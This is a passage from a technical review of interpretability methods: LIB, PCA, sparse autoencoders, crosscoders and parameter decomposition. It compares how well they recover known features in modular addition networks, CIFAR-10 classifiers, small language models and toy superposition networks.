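where *u*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* and *r*ⱼₖ is how strongly its direction feeds neuron *k*. The network under study stays as it was, unlike in brain-inspired modular training. Only the description of it changes.

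The main experiments used a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, and a crosscoder with 1,536 features. Without the penalty, the leading feature provided 30% of the total contribution to a neuron, ignoring signs. The penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 92% with a 25% increase. The trade-off looked similar in other language models with up to about a billion parameters.

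The leading features also accounted for more of the recovered performance. When the researchers removed all the other features in the middle layer, a crosscoder with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance that its full reconstruction had recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. Explanations of the features written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, were about as accurate as those without the penalty. But reconstruction error understates how much a strong penalty reduces performance. With a penalty that raised the error by only about 20%, the crosscoder recovered half as much of the model's performance in that layer as the unpenalised one did.

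The researchers then applied the penalty to a one-layer transformer that does modular addition. Reconstruction error rose sharply once the leading feature's share passed 60%. They suggest this is because each neuron needs at least a sine and a cosine, which carry separate information.

A simple case shows how large this effect could be. If a neuron draws equally on cos θ and sin θ, where θ is an angle on one of the network's circles, the larger of the two contributes 0.90 on average over the circle and the smaller 0.37, so the leading feature's share is 71%. A different pair of axes would raise the share for this neuron but not for the others, because Yip and colleagues found that neurons at the same frequency have many different preferred directions. Any additional waves in the neuron would lower the share further. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by checking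 which features the crosscoder lost.

On this measure, the penalty did much better on the language models than on the small modular addition network, so someone who had tried it only on modular addition might have dropped it. The addition network uses all its frequencies on every question, whereas a story model may use a given feature for only a few words in a thousand.

We can also learn more from the failure on modular addition than from the success on the story model, because we know the right answer for the addition network and why one of its neurons might need two features. In the story model, we don't know whether the penalty found separate features that were already there or forced a tidier description onto neurons that really combine several, since the low reconstruction error is compatible with both.

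### Why a circle is awkward for single directions

A position on a circle takes two numbers to describe. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) explains that each frequency in modular addition therefore takes up two dimensions if the weights are real numbers, but would need only one component if they were complex. The only exceptions are the constant and, for an even modulus, the wave that alternates between 1 and −1, which need only one dimension each even with real weights. Rangamani found the same pattern in trained recurrent networks, where six to eight frequencies were significant, depending on the run, and the weight matrices always had twice as many independent directions.

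Activations vary equally along every direction in the plane of a circle, so PCA may return any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane. A fair score should count any such pair as correct, and the labels that Bushnaq and colleagues use allow this.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a more serious problem. Their feature strengths usually can't be negative, so two perpendicular axes require four directions. On a circle of radius 1, a point on one of these directions needs one feature at strength 1, but a point halfway between two neighbouring directions needs both at 0.71, a total of 1.41. With eight directions, the highest total is 1.08. With a separate direction for every point in use, it is always 1. The usual SAE penalty is proportional to this total, so it favours dividing the circle among as many features as the SAE has available.

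An SAE trained on the addition network's embedding could assign one feature to each of the 113 numbers. Only one feature would be active at a time, each would have an obvious meaning ("the number is 57"), and the reconstruction could be exact. With five equally strong frequencies and circles of radius 1, the total strength of the active features would be √5, or 2.24, compared with an average of 6.37 if the features were cosines and sines. One feature per number therefore scores better on the SAE's training objective. But these features don't show that 57 lies next to 58 on one circle and far from it on another, and the network uses those positions to add.

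One possible remedy is to let a feature have more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) defines such features and uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for irreducible ones, which do not split into separate one-dimensional features. It found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. An SAE's output can therefore contain a circle, but recognising it takes a further step. A score computed separately for each direction would not detect the circle.

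### What an SAE test on a known network looks like

Plain SAEs have not been tested directly on modular addition, so the crosscoder experiment is the closest substitute. It measured reconstruction error and the leading feature's share, but not how many frequencies the features recovered. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a more complete test on a different controlled network, where the researchers know which directions the neuron layer can write to its output. The test compared an SAE trained on that output with a transcoder, a similar tool that predicts the layer's output from its input.

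The SAE had a low reconstruction error, 3.8% of the variation in the activations, but its directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 with the true ones, or an angle of about 62 degrees. The transcoder had an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.709, or about 45 degrees. The ranking was the same for other versions of both tools, each trained with three seeds. According to *Sparse Transformer*, the transcoder did better because it has to reproduce what the layer does, while an SAE can copy activations using directions that the layer does not use.

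This is direct evidence that low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee the right features. It doesn't show how either tool would do on circles, and a transcoder could divide a circle into pieces just as an SAE can.

### Gradients find the waves

LIB chooses its directions using a matrix of gradient products averaged over inputs. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses the same kind of matrix, the average gradient outer product, to learn modular arithmetic without a neural network. Its method repeatedly fits a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. After each fit, the method calculates which directions in the input affect the predictions most and gives them more weight in the next round of comparisons. Accuracy on unseen pairs of numbers rose from near zero to 100%.

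The resulting matrix consists of circulant blocks. In a circulant matrix, each row is the row above shifted by one place, so each entry depends only on how far apart its row and column numbers are on the clock face. The natural directions of such a matrix are cosines and sines. If it is also symmetric, the cosine and sine of each frequency have equal weight, so the matrix determines the plane of each circle but no axes within it. The study found the same block structure in neural networks that had learned modular arithmetic.

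This is good evidence that gradients can reveal the waves and that the waves don't depend on neurons or ordinary training. It is weaker evidence that gradients work well for finding features, because a block pattern doesn't show how cleanly the method separates a network's few key frequencies from the rest.

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of how features form during training. In this theory, inactive neurons slowly turn towards useful directions until one becomes active and the loss drops, and then the process repeats. For networks that square their activations and start from very small weights, the paper derives the order in which the waves appear, from the largest coefficient to the smallest. A theory like this could one day supply the known answer in advance, so that researchers wouldn't have to work out the frequencies again for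 each network. It does not extract features from a trained network.

### Taking apart the weights

Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights, rather than its activations, into simple parts, aiming for only a few to matter on any one input. Each basic part reads from one direction and writes to one direction. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* (2025) explains why this should work well for circular representations. Suppose a network stores the time of day as an angle, and one of its mechanisms adds three hours by turning the angle 45 degrees. Two basic parts are enough to do this for every time of day. A transcoder would tend to use a separate feature for each time, and would have to link each one to the feature for three hours later.

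No published test settles whether parameter decomposition works on modular addition. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports success on three kinds of toy problem, none of which is modular addition. *Interpreting LM Parameters*, from the AI company Goodfire, applies a newer version to a small language model and mentions an earlier success with induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Goodfire also argues that these methods should not split one feature into many, as SAEs do. The circles in a modular addition network would be a good test of that claim.

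They would also test the method's main assumption. A reply in the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a post about the same work, says that circuits become much easier to separate once they are not in use nearly all the time. Parameter decomposition groups basic parts into one mechanism when they matter on the same inputs. In the clock algorithm, every frequency contributes to the score on every question, so this rule would correctly join the cosine and sine of each frequency but might also join all five frequencies into a single mechanism.

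A pizza network might be easier to separate, because each of its frequencies contributes almost nothing for some pairs of inputs. The method could remove that frequency on those pairs with little effect on the output.

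## What does a CIFAR-10 network test that modular addition does not?

A CIFAR-10 network tests whether a feature-finding method works on natural data, in a network that makes many mistakes and whose algorithm nobody knows. LIB, which ranks directions by their effect on the next layer and their variance, did better on CIFAR-10 than on modular addition. Bushnaq and colleagues found that it needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of all five networks and isolated one direction separating animals from vehicles. But they had no known answer to check the features against, and their networks classify fewer than half of the photographs correctly.

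### What changes when the inputs are photographs

| | Modular addition | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | One-layer transformer | Two hidden layers of 60 ReLU neurons |
| Inputs available for testing | All 12,769 pairs | 10,000 test photographs |
| Accuracy | 100% | 46.6% to 48.4% |
| What researchers know of the algorithm | Waves at a few key frequencies | Nothing established |
| What they can compare a feature with | Its frequencies | The ten class labels |

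Photographs differ mostly in ways that have little to do with their labels, such as lighting, background and the position of the object. In modular addition, the input contains only the two numbers. CIFAR-10 is therefore a harder test of whether a method can ignore large but useless variation, and PCA should do badly on it.

Researchers can test an image network only on a sample of photographs, which limits how precisely they can measure its accuracy. For a network that gets about 47% of 10,000 photographs right, the standard error is half a percentage point.

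Ablation is harder to interpret on a CIFAR-10 network because the network makes many mistakes. A pruned addition network that still gets 99.9% of pairs right must give the same answer as the original on almost every pair. But if a CIFAR-10 network gets 4,760 of 10,000 photographs right and a pruned version gets 4,750 right, the two could be right about largely different sets of photographs. Similar accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that the pruned network works in the same way as the original.

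### Scoring without a known answer

One common approach avoids this problem by comparing the pruned network with the original instead of with the labels. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes it as finding a circuit that replicates the full network's behaviour and then working out what the circuit's parts do. A network contains too many possible circuits to test each one, so researchers usually score components one at a time and keep those that seem to matter. They then interpret the result, typically using both data analysis and human judgment.

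Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the edge-removal test from modular addition on CIFAR-10, this time keeping accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. On 10,000 photographs, the number classified correctly could therefore change by at most ten, even if more individual predictions changed. A stricter test would also count how often the pruned and original networks choose the same class. A basis that needs fewer connections gives a simpler description of the network, but the number of connections doesn't show whether the features mean anything.

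Researchers can use the labels to check some of the features a method finds, but only for distinctions the labels contain, and they have some freedom in choosing which distinction to test. There are 511 ways to split ten classes into two groups, so a researcher who looks at enough directions will find one that roughly matches some grouping. A match with the split between animals and vehicles is less likely to be a coincidence because that split is a natural one.

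A match with the labels also doesn't show what the direction responds to. Ships and airplanes often have sea or sky behind them, so a direction that detects blue backgrounds would separate many vehicles from animals. Bushnaq and colleagues expect their networks to rely on simple cues such as hue and brightness. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so it would learn equally well if someone scrambled the pixels of every photograph in the same way.

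A researcher can then test whether the network uses the direction by removing the feature, or by setting it to the value it should have and seeing whether the network's answers improve. Setting the value requires a label for each photograph, but no theory of how the network works.

### Fewer connections in every layer

Bushnaq and colleagues compared LIB with PCA at each of the three steps between layers for each of the five seeds, and LIB needed fewer connections in all 15 comparisons. In the network they show, 25 connections between each pair of layers were enough to preserve good performance. Between the two hidden layers, that is about 0.7% of the 3,600 possible connections.

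This result is more consistent than the one on modular addition, where LIB needed fewer connections across the neurons in only three of five networks. However, part of the advantage follows from LIB's design. The first hidden layer computes 60 weighted sums of the pixel values, so at most 60 of the 3,072 input directions can affect anything later. LIB finds these directions and gives the rest little or no weight, whereas the 60 sums may draw on any number of PCA's directions.

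One of the three steps in such a network is also purely linear, though which one depends on whether the researchers record activations before or after ReLU. In that step, each LIB feature connects to at most one feature in the next layer, for the same reason as in a fully linear network, so LIB's connections there must be sparse.

The step between the two hidden layers is a fairer test, because it includes a ReLU and both layers have the same number of neurons. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA there too, in all five networks. So LIB does have an advantage on this task, though "every layer" makes the evidence sound more varied than it is. The experiment also compares LIB only with PCA.

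### A direction that separates animals from vehicles

In one network's interaction graph, Bushnaq and colleagues noticed a path of thick edges from the input to the output. They inspected the features along it and found that all of them helped distinguish animals from vehicles.

They first measured how well the whole network distinguishes animals from vehicles. The network gives a probability for each of the ten classes, and adding up the probabilities within each group turns it into a classifier for the two groups. It chooses the right group for 88.2% of photographs. Always answering "animal" would be right 60% of the time, because six of the ten classes are animals.

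They also used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen vehicle gets a higher vehicle score than a randomly chosen animal. An uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every vehicle above every animal has an AUROC of 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff used to separate the groups or on how many photographs each group contains.

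The LIB direction in the final layer had an AUROC of 0.932 on its own, compared with 0.946 for the whole network. In each layer, including the pixels, LIB captured the distinction in one direction, while PCA spread it over several. LIB consistently isolated the distinction better than PCA across the five seeds.

The way LIB works suggests why. LIB and PCA use the same directions in the output layer. The network's ten output scores probably vary a lot between animals and vehicles, because a photograph that looks like a cat usually also looks somewhat like a dog and very little like a truck. In each earlier layer, LIB finds the direction that most influences this difference, whereas PCA on the pixels probably finds overall brightness before anything to do with animals.

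LIB's success here therefore depends on the distinction being prominent in the output. A feature that has only a small effect on the ten scores would rank low, even if a person could easily interpret it. The distinction between animals and vehicles is also the only feature that Bushnaq and colleagues interpret in these networks. They don't say what the other directions represent, or how the network distinguishes cats from frogs.

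The direction in the pixels is a pattern of 3,072 weights, one for each colour value, and the feature is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its weight. Such a sum can respond to blue in the upper part of a photograph, but it can't detect a wheel that could appear anywhere in the photograph.

### What the unexplained variance means

The label explains 54% of the direction's variance. If the direction represented only the label, it would have one value for all animals and another for all vehicles, and the label would explain all of the variance. Bushnaq and colleagues suggested that the direction could have a second function, or that the rest of the variance could be noise.

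The figure follows almost directly from the AUROC. If the direction's values form bell curves of equal width for animals and vehicles, an AUROC of 0.932 means the centres of the curves are 2.11 standard deviations apart. With 60% animals and 40% vehicles, the variance between the groups is 0.6 × 0.4 × 2.11², or about 1.07, times the variance within each group. The label therefore explains 1.07/2.07, or about 52%, of the total variance.

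So any direction that separates the groups about this well would leave nearly half of its variance unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues needed an intervention to find out whether the remaining variance is noise or does something else.

### Testing the correction experiment

They replaced the direction's value for each animal photograph with the average over animals, and for each vehicle photograph with the average over vehicles. Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. They take this as evidence that they had interpreted the feature correctly.

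But the intervention also gives the network information it didn't have, the true group of every photograph. This information should improve its accuracy at choosing the class, and we need to know by how much to judge the result.

Out of every 1,000 photographs, the network puts 882 in the right group and gets the exact class right for 476. Assuming that all 476 are among the 882, it finds the right class for 476/882, or 54%, of the photographs it groups correctly. At the same rate, giving it the right group for the other 118 would add 64 correct answers, for a total of 540. Accuracy would therefore rise from 47.6% to about 54%, which is close to the 54.6% that Bushnaq and colleagues observed.

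This estimate depends on assumptions that are only roughly true. The 118 photographs are probably harder than average, since the network confused an animal with a vehicle, so it might classify fewer than 54% of them correctly even with the correction. The correction could also fix some photographs outside the 118. For a photograph of an animal, the most probable class can be "ship" even when the animal probabilities add up to more than the vehicle probabilities, and that photograph counts as being in the right group. Because the estimate could be off in either direction, the difference between 54% and 54.6% is too small to interpret.

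Still, the gain shows that the direction distinguishes animals from vehicles and that the network uses it to choose a class. If the direction were unrelated to that distinction, its average would be nearly the same for both groups, and the intervention would give the network no information about the group. If no later layer used the direction, changing it would have no effect.

The experiment also makes it unlikely that the unexplained variance reflects a large second function. Setting the direction to an average removes all the variation within each group. If the network had been using that variation to tell cats from frogs, accuracy should have fallen below what perfect knowledge of the group would give, and it didn't fall clearly below that estimate of 54%. But if all 118 photographs had become correct, accuracy would have reached 59.4%, so a loss of a few points could be hidden in the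 total.

We could replace the rough estimate with an exact one by leaving the activations unchanged and restricting the prediction to classes in the correct group. For a photograph of an animal, we would take the highest-scoring animal class. If accuracy were 57%, for example, the intervention's 54.6% would be 2.4 points lower, and the direction would probably have a second function. If accuracy were also 54.6%, the intervention would have had the same effect on accuracy as supplying the group label.

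The claim that one direction is "almost solely responsible" for the distinction needs different controls, which Bushnaq and colleagues don't report. Applying the same correction to the best PCA direction would probably raise accuracy too, because that direction carries some information about the group. If the claim is right, LIB's direction should produce a clearly larger gain, and LIB's other directions should produce almost none. Correcting a random direction would show the gain expected by chance.

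A more demanding test would be to supply the wrong group, for example by giving every animal photograph the average value for vehicles along this direction. If the network relies on this direction alone, it should then call nearly all animals vehicles, and its accuracy on those photographs should fall almost to zero. If it still put many of them in the right group, it would have to be getting the information from somewhere else too.

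### Clusters of neurons in CIFAR-10 networks

Other researchers have looked for structure in CIFAR-10 networks by grouping the neurons themselves. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a network as a graph in which the neurons are nodes and the size of each weight is the strength of a connection. A standard algorithm, spectral clustering, then divides the neurons into groups with strong connections inside and weak connections between them. The quality of the division is

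n-cut = Σ (strength of the connections leaving cluster *i*) / (total connection strength of the neurons in cluster *i*)

with one term for each cluster. Dividing the n-cut by the number of clusters gives the average share of a cluster's connection strength that leads outside it, so a lower value means better separation.

Any uneven set of weights forms clusters to some extent. The researchers therefore shuffled the weights within each layer 320 times and counted a network as clusterable only if its n-cut was lower than that of every shuffled copy. This control is useful for any claim about modules because it shows how much structure would appear by chance.

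The researchers trained networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and gradually pruned (removed) 90% of the weights. All ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, passed the test, as did seven of ten trained on handwritten digits. Only one of ten passed on CIFAR-10, which the researchers had converted to greyscale and shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled copies.

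With dropout, nine of ten CIFAR-10 networks passed, but the clusters were far from separate. On average, 46% of a cluster's connection strength led outside it, compared with 50% in the shuffled copies.

Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tested a much better CIFAR-10 classifier in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, which supersedes the earlier paper. The classifier was a version of VGG-16, a convolutional network that applies small filters across the whole image. They used 12 clusters instead of four, and 50 shuffled copies instead of 320.

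| CIFAR-10 network | Test accuracy | More clusterable than all shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, pruned, no dropout | 41.5% | 1 of 10 |
| Fully connected, pruned, with dropout | 42.2% | 9 of 10 |
| VGG, not pruned | 87.1% to 89.9% | 1 of 25 |
| VGG, pruned, no dropout | 88.1% to 90.9% | 0 of 15 |
| VGG, pruned, with dropout | 90.2% to 90.5% | 9 of 10 |

Whether a pruned network formed clusters depended on dropout, and a network with 90% accuracy was no more likely to form them than one with 42%. Low accuracy alone therefore does not explain the poor results for the small CIFAR-10 networks.

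Filan and colleagues conclude that fully connected networks trained to classify images are reliably clusterable unless training penalises large weights. Their evidence comes from networks trained on images of digits and clothing. The later paper's results do not include the small CIFAR-10 networks, most of which had failed the test when trained without dropout.

Clusters in the weights also needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. In a 2020 experiment, researchers trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels and passed the test for clusters. Finding modules in a CIFAR-10 network therefore doesn't show that the modules represent features of the photographs.

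### Training a network to form clusters

Instead of looking for clusters in an ordinary network, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, reward the network for forming them during training. They used the method on both CIFAR-10 and modular addition. For a layer with weights *W*ᵢⱼ, they define clusterability as

*C* = (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over connections within a cluster) / (sum of *W*ᵢⱼ² over all connections)

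*C* is calculated from squared weights, so large weights count for more. If a layer has just two connections, one of weight 3 inside a cluster and one of weight 1 between clusters, *C* is 9/10. With four equal clusters and random weights, it is about 0.25. Dividing an ordinary CIFAR-10 network into two clusters gave a *C* of only 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance.

Training then minimises the usual prediction loss minus λ*C*, where λ sets the strength of the reward. The researchers choose the clusters in advance, as equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, and training moves the computation into these blocks. As with brain-inspired modular training, this produces a different network, which doesn't show how an ordinarily trained network works.

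The CIFAR-10 network has one convolutional layer followed by fully connected layers. Its reported accuracy is above 95% for every class. A larger convolutional network from 2012 reached only 87% on test images, so the reported accuracy was probably measured on the training images.

Golechha and colleagues tested each of the four clusters by running the network with only that cluster switched on, and then with only that cluster switched off. One cluster was enough on its own to identify deer, and accuracy on deer dropped sharply without it. Another did the same for trucks. A third mainly identified ships but also helped with airplanes and birds. They suggest that these three classes share a pointed front, but blue backgrounds would explain the grouping just as well.

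The scores by class can also be high when the network recognises nothing. Accuracy on deer is the share of deer photographs that the network labels as deer. If switching off the other clusters made the network label every photograph as deer, it would score 100% on deer. The researchers would also need to report how often the network labels other animals as deer with each cluster left on alone.

They then pruned the network separately for each class to find the smallest circuit that could still identify it. In a network trained without the reward, these circuits had 61.25% more parameters on average (33% to 90% for individual classes). Smaller circuits are easier to study, but some reduction is expected because, with four separate clusters, about three quarters of a layer's weights are close to zero. A fairer comparison would use a network trained with an ordinary weight penalty, which gave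 most of the benefit in Nainani's study of brain-inspired training.

A one-layer transformer learned to solve modular addition completely while every part of it became almost perfectly clusterable. Its embedding contained a few strong frequencies, much like the embedding of the network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the two networks use the same algorithm, but networks that use the clock algorithm and networks that use the pizza algorithm both have such embeddings, so the embedding doesn't show which of the two this network uses.

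They also say that the modular network is much easier to interpret because separate clusters leave fewer possible circuits to search, but they don't measure how much easier the analysis became. Since the answer for modular addition is known, they could have run a better test by labelling the neurons with their frequencies and checking whether each cluster handled its own or every frequency was spread over all four. This check, which nobody could carry out on CIFAR-10, would be informative either way, because a network can keep its weights within blocks and still split a single frequency between them.

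*Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability* (Golechha, Cope and Schoots, 2024), an earlier four-page paper, used a similar method and reported separate and smaller circuits for CIFAR-10 classes. Golechha withdrew it in July 2025, after the longer paper had appeared.

### How well do such weak networks represent image models?

The networks used to test LIB do only slightly better on CIFAR-10 than logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Logistic regression scores each class by a weighted sum of the pixel values and reaches 41% accuracy. The networks' two hidden layers raise this by between 5.6 and 7.4 percentage points.

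This matters for the direction that separates animals from vehicles. LIB found a version of it in the pixels, where it is a weighted sum, as in logistic regression. Someone could train logistic regression directly on the two groups and measure its AUROC. If it were close to 0.93, computing the feature would require no hidden layers, and finding it would be weak evidence that a method can follow a computation through several layers.

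The 2012 network with 87% accuracy was convolutional. Such a network applies the same filter at every position, so it can detect an edge or a wheel wherever one appears and combine these into larger shapes. Bushnaq and colleagues left convolutional networks out because they would first have had to adapt LIB. The experiment therefore shows that LIB can pick out a simple cue in a network that relies on simple cues, but not whether it could separate the features of a network that recognises shapes.

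A CIFAR-10 network with high accuracy may not be a reliable guide either. Filan and colleagues also tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and all six were more clusterable than nearly all of their shuffled copies. Among their CIFAR-10 networks, this was true only with dropout and pruning. Even networks with the same basic design, VGG-16, gave different results on the two datasets. The networks also differed in how they were trained, so we can't say whether the training or the data was responsible. But someone who had studied only the unpruned CIFAR-10 networks would have expected the ImageNet networks to fail this test.

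Some recent work skips CIFAR-10 and applies sparse autoencoders to larger image networks. *SALVE* (2025) trains them on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, an image transformer. For ResNet-18, it uses the 512 activations that remain after the network averages over all positions in the image, so a feature doesn't need a separate direction for each place it might appear.

*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) studies a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Its autoencoders have 16 times as many directions as the layer has dimensions and use 32 of them at a time. One of the middle layers contained features for poses and for animals in general, while features in later layers seemed to respond to particular species. This progression is more gradual than what LIB found in small CIFAR-10 networks, where a single direction separated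 animals from vehicles all the way from the pixels to the output. The two studies used different methods on different networks, so the contrast could come from either. The InceptionV1 interpretations also rest on people's judgment of what the features respond to, and there is no known answer to check them against.

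## Why did success on small networks not carry over to language models?

LIB probably failed on language models because these models represent more features than their layers have dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues favour this explanation but didn't test it, and they couldn't have discovered the problem from modular addition or CIFAR-10. Researchers have since designed small networks to contain overlapping features. Methods that did well on those networks later gave useful but incomplete results on a small language model.

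### LIB on two language models

Bushnaq and colleagues applied LIB to two language models, OpenAI's GPT2-small and TinyStories-1M, which generates simple children's stories. Both models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. GPT2-small has 12 layers, 85 million parameters (not counting embeddings) and a residual stream with 768 dimensions. TinyStories-1M has 8 layers, one million parameters and 64 dimensions.

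In GPT2-small, the first four LIB directions are interpretable, and all four represent position in the text. The first distinguishes the first token from the rest, the second rises steadily with position, and the third and fourth rise and fall in waves. Position explains about 97% of the variance in these directions. PCA gave very similar results, so LIB's extra step did not make the features easier to interpret.

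Most of the other directions had no clear meaning. The researchers looked at texts from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest, and this ruled out explanations that would otherwise have looked convincing. Direction 109, for example, responds most strongly to "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and to surnames beginning with H, but neither pattern explains the texts in the middle of its range. Direction 105 came closer to having a clear meaning, since it responds to the first token of surnames and brand names such as "Tupperware", though with exceptions. The researchers also picked three directions at random from the same layer, and none had an interpretation that held across its range.

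The interaction graph was also hard to interpret. The features for position connected strongly to most of the attention layer's outputs, as expected, because attention often depends on position. The researchers could make little sense of the other connections, and they found no modules.

They also repeated the edge-removal test, this time keeping the loss within 0.1 of the original. An increase of 0.1 lowers the probability of the right next token by about 10% on average, which they call a relatively large change. They could remove 80% to 95% of the connections, but nearly as many with PCA as with LIB. LIB tended to need fewer connections than PCA in most of the neuron layers and some early attention layers, though the results were noisy.

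Even 95% leaves too many connections to inspect by hand. Two layers with 768 features each have 589,824 possible connections, and 5% of them is about 29,500. By comparison, 82 connections across the neurons were enough in the addition network analysed earlier, and the image network needed only 25 between each pair of layers.

LIB did somewhat better on TinyStories-1M, where it needed fewer connections than PCA in every attention and neuron layer. But the researchers say that a similar improvement on GPT2-small, such as removing 90% of connections instead of 80%, would still not have met their goal.

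In the language models, as in most of the addition networks, LIB's features were no easier to interpret than PCA's. The very small number of connections in the small networks is what did not carry over.

### More features than dimensions

If a language model stores thousands of features in 768 dimensions, LIB has to mix them, because it can't return more than 768 directions.

In the earlier example of three colours in two dimensions, the colours' directions are 120 degrees apart, and usually only one colour is active. If all three are equally common, the activations vary equally in every direction, so PCA's choice of perpendicular pair is arbitrary. When only red is active, ReLU switches off the other two outputs, and the gradient points along red's direction. Averaged over the three colours, the gradients are also equally strong in every direction, so LIB returns an arbitrary perpendicular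 pair too.

If LIB chooses red's direction and the one at right angles to it, red has coordinates (1, 0), green (−0.5, 0.87) and blue (−0.5, −0.87). The first direction responds to all three colours and the second to two of them. Linking these two directions to the three colour outputs therefore takes five connections, while a separate direction for each colour would need only three. Superposition can thus cause both problems LIB had with language models, mixed features and dense connections.

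Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues found the features of sparse autoencoders, which allow for superposition, easier to interpret than LIB's, though they call this a subjective impression and, in their conclusion, describe the explanation itself as speculation. Someone replying in the discussion below Apollo Research's summary of the work also gave as their "best guess" that language models have sparse, overcomplete features.

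A direct test would be to extend LIB to overcomplete sets of directions and see whether it does better. The researchers list this as future work.

### Too little data

Calculating gradients takes much more computing power than recording activations. For GPT2-small, Bushnaq and colleagues ran PCA on 50,000 sequences but calculated LIB's gradients on only 500, or 512,000 tokens. Even that took about 24 hours on an A100 GPU. For TinyStories-1M, they used 50,000 sequences, or ten million tokens. GPT2-small has twelve times as many dimensions as TinyStories-1M, but LIB had only about a twentieth as many tokens.

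This could be why LIB did better on the smaller model, but the model's size may also be responsible. Running LIB on TinyStories-1M with only 500 sequences would have helped separate the two explanations, but the paper reports no such experiment. A shortage of data can't explain the whole failure, because LIB found no modules or interpretable features in TinyStories-1M even with ten million tokens.

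### Attention that barely responds to small changes

A reader of Apollo Research's post suggested that saturated attention might have distorted LIB's results. Attention heads use softmax to divide their attention between positions. If two positions have equal scores, each gets half. If one score is 10 higher, that position gets 99.995%. The head is then saturated, and a small change in the score makes almost no difference. The gradient of the share is only 0.000045, compared with 0.25 when the scores are equal. LIB would therefore rank a direction that controls this head near the bottom, even if a large change along it would move the head's attention to another position.

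According to the reply, saturation was probably not the main problem, because averaging the gradients along a whole path from a baseline should then have helped noticeably, but it had given similar results. In the example, averaging over all differences from 0 to 10 gives a gradient of 0.05, about 1,100 times as large as the gradient at the end of the path. Another argument in the reply was that a saturated head really is insensitive to small changes and can pass on at most one bit of information, though that bit may be important.

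This answer is reasonable but includes no figures. Two later papers that share authors with LIB, *Interpretability in Parameter Space* and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, still list saturated attention among the weaknesses of gradient-based measures.

LIB's use of a single basis for all inputs may also have contributed. The addition network uses the same waves for every pair of numbers, while a language model presumably uses different features for a recipe and a legal contract. The LIB paper doesn't examine whether a single basis is a greater drawback in language models than in small networks.

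### What the two small tasks could have revealed

Neither task was chosen for having more features than dimensions. The addition network has far more dimensions than waves, and its waves are all active at once, which doesn't suit superposition. The CIFAR-10 networks may have had more features than their 60 neurons per layer, but without a list of those features, nobody could have told whether LIB missed any.

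The tasks couldn't have revealed a problem with saturated attention either. The CIFAR-10 networks have no attention, and the attention weights in the addition network vary smoothly around one half.

The researchers could easily have detected a sensitivity to small samples by calculating LIB from a few dozen photographs or pairs of numbers and checking how much the directions changed. This would have shown how quickly LIB gets worse as data runs short, though not how much text it needs for GPT2-small.

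### A small network with planted features

*Interpretability in Parameter Space*, a January 2025 paper by Lee Sharkey and four of LIB's authors, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition, an early version of the weight-splitting approach described above. The paper tested the method on networks set up so that their features overlapped.

The method splits the network's weights into components and trains them to add up to the original weights. For each batch of inputs, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output, then runs the network with only the most important ones. Training also adjusts the components so that these few reproduce the original output. A further penalty favours simple components, meaning ones that read from and write to few directions.

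The first test network comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*. It has to copy its input through a layer that is too narrow:

output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

In the smaller version, *x* is a list of five numbers, most of them zero, and *W* maps it to two dimensions. Each column of *W* is the direction representing one of the five inputs, and after training these directions often form a regular pentagon. A larger version maps 40 inputs to ten dimensions.

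The researchers choose the number of features and can read their directions off *W*. The right answer is a set of five components, each containing one column of *W* and zeros everywhere else. Standard ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, can find at most two components because *W* has only two rows. LIB would also return at most two directions in the middle layer, so testing it on this network would have revealed its main limitation within minutes.

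Splitting the weights avoids the limit because *W* contains ten weights, even though the layer has only two dimensions. Five components fit into those ten weights, although the directions they write to still overlap in the layer. A commenter on Apollo Research's earlier post had suggested that a network could have too many features for its activations but not for its weights.

### Scoring the recovery

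The main score is the mean max cosine similarity:

MMCS = average over features *j* of [the largest cos(*P*(*c*, *j*), *W*(*j*)) over all components *c*]

*W*(*j*) is column *j* of the original matrix, and *P*(*c*, *j*) is the same column of component *c*. The score for each planted feature is based on the component that best matches its direction. A second score compares the lengths of the matched columns and is 1 when they are equal.

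| Network | MMCS | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 |

These similarities correspond to angles of about 4 and 5 degrees, so the method found the directions almost exactly. The components were slightly too short, as SAE features tend to be.

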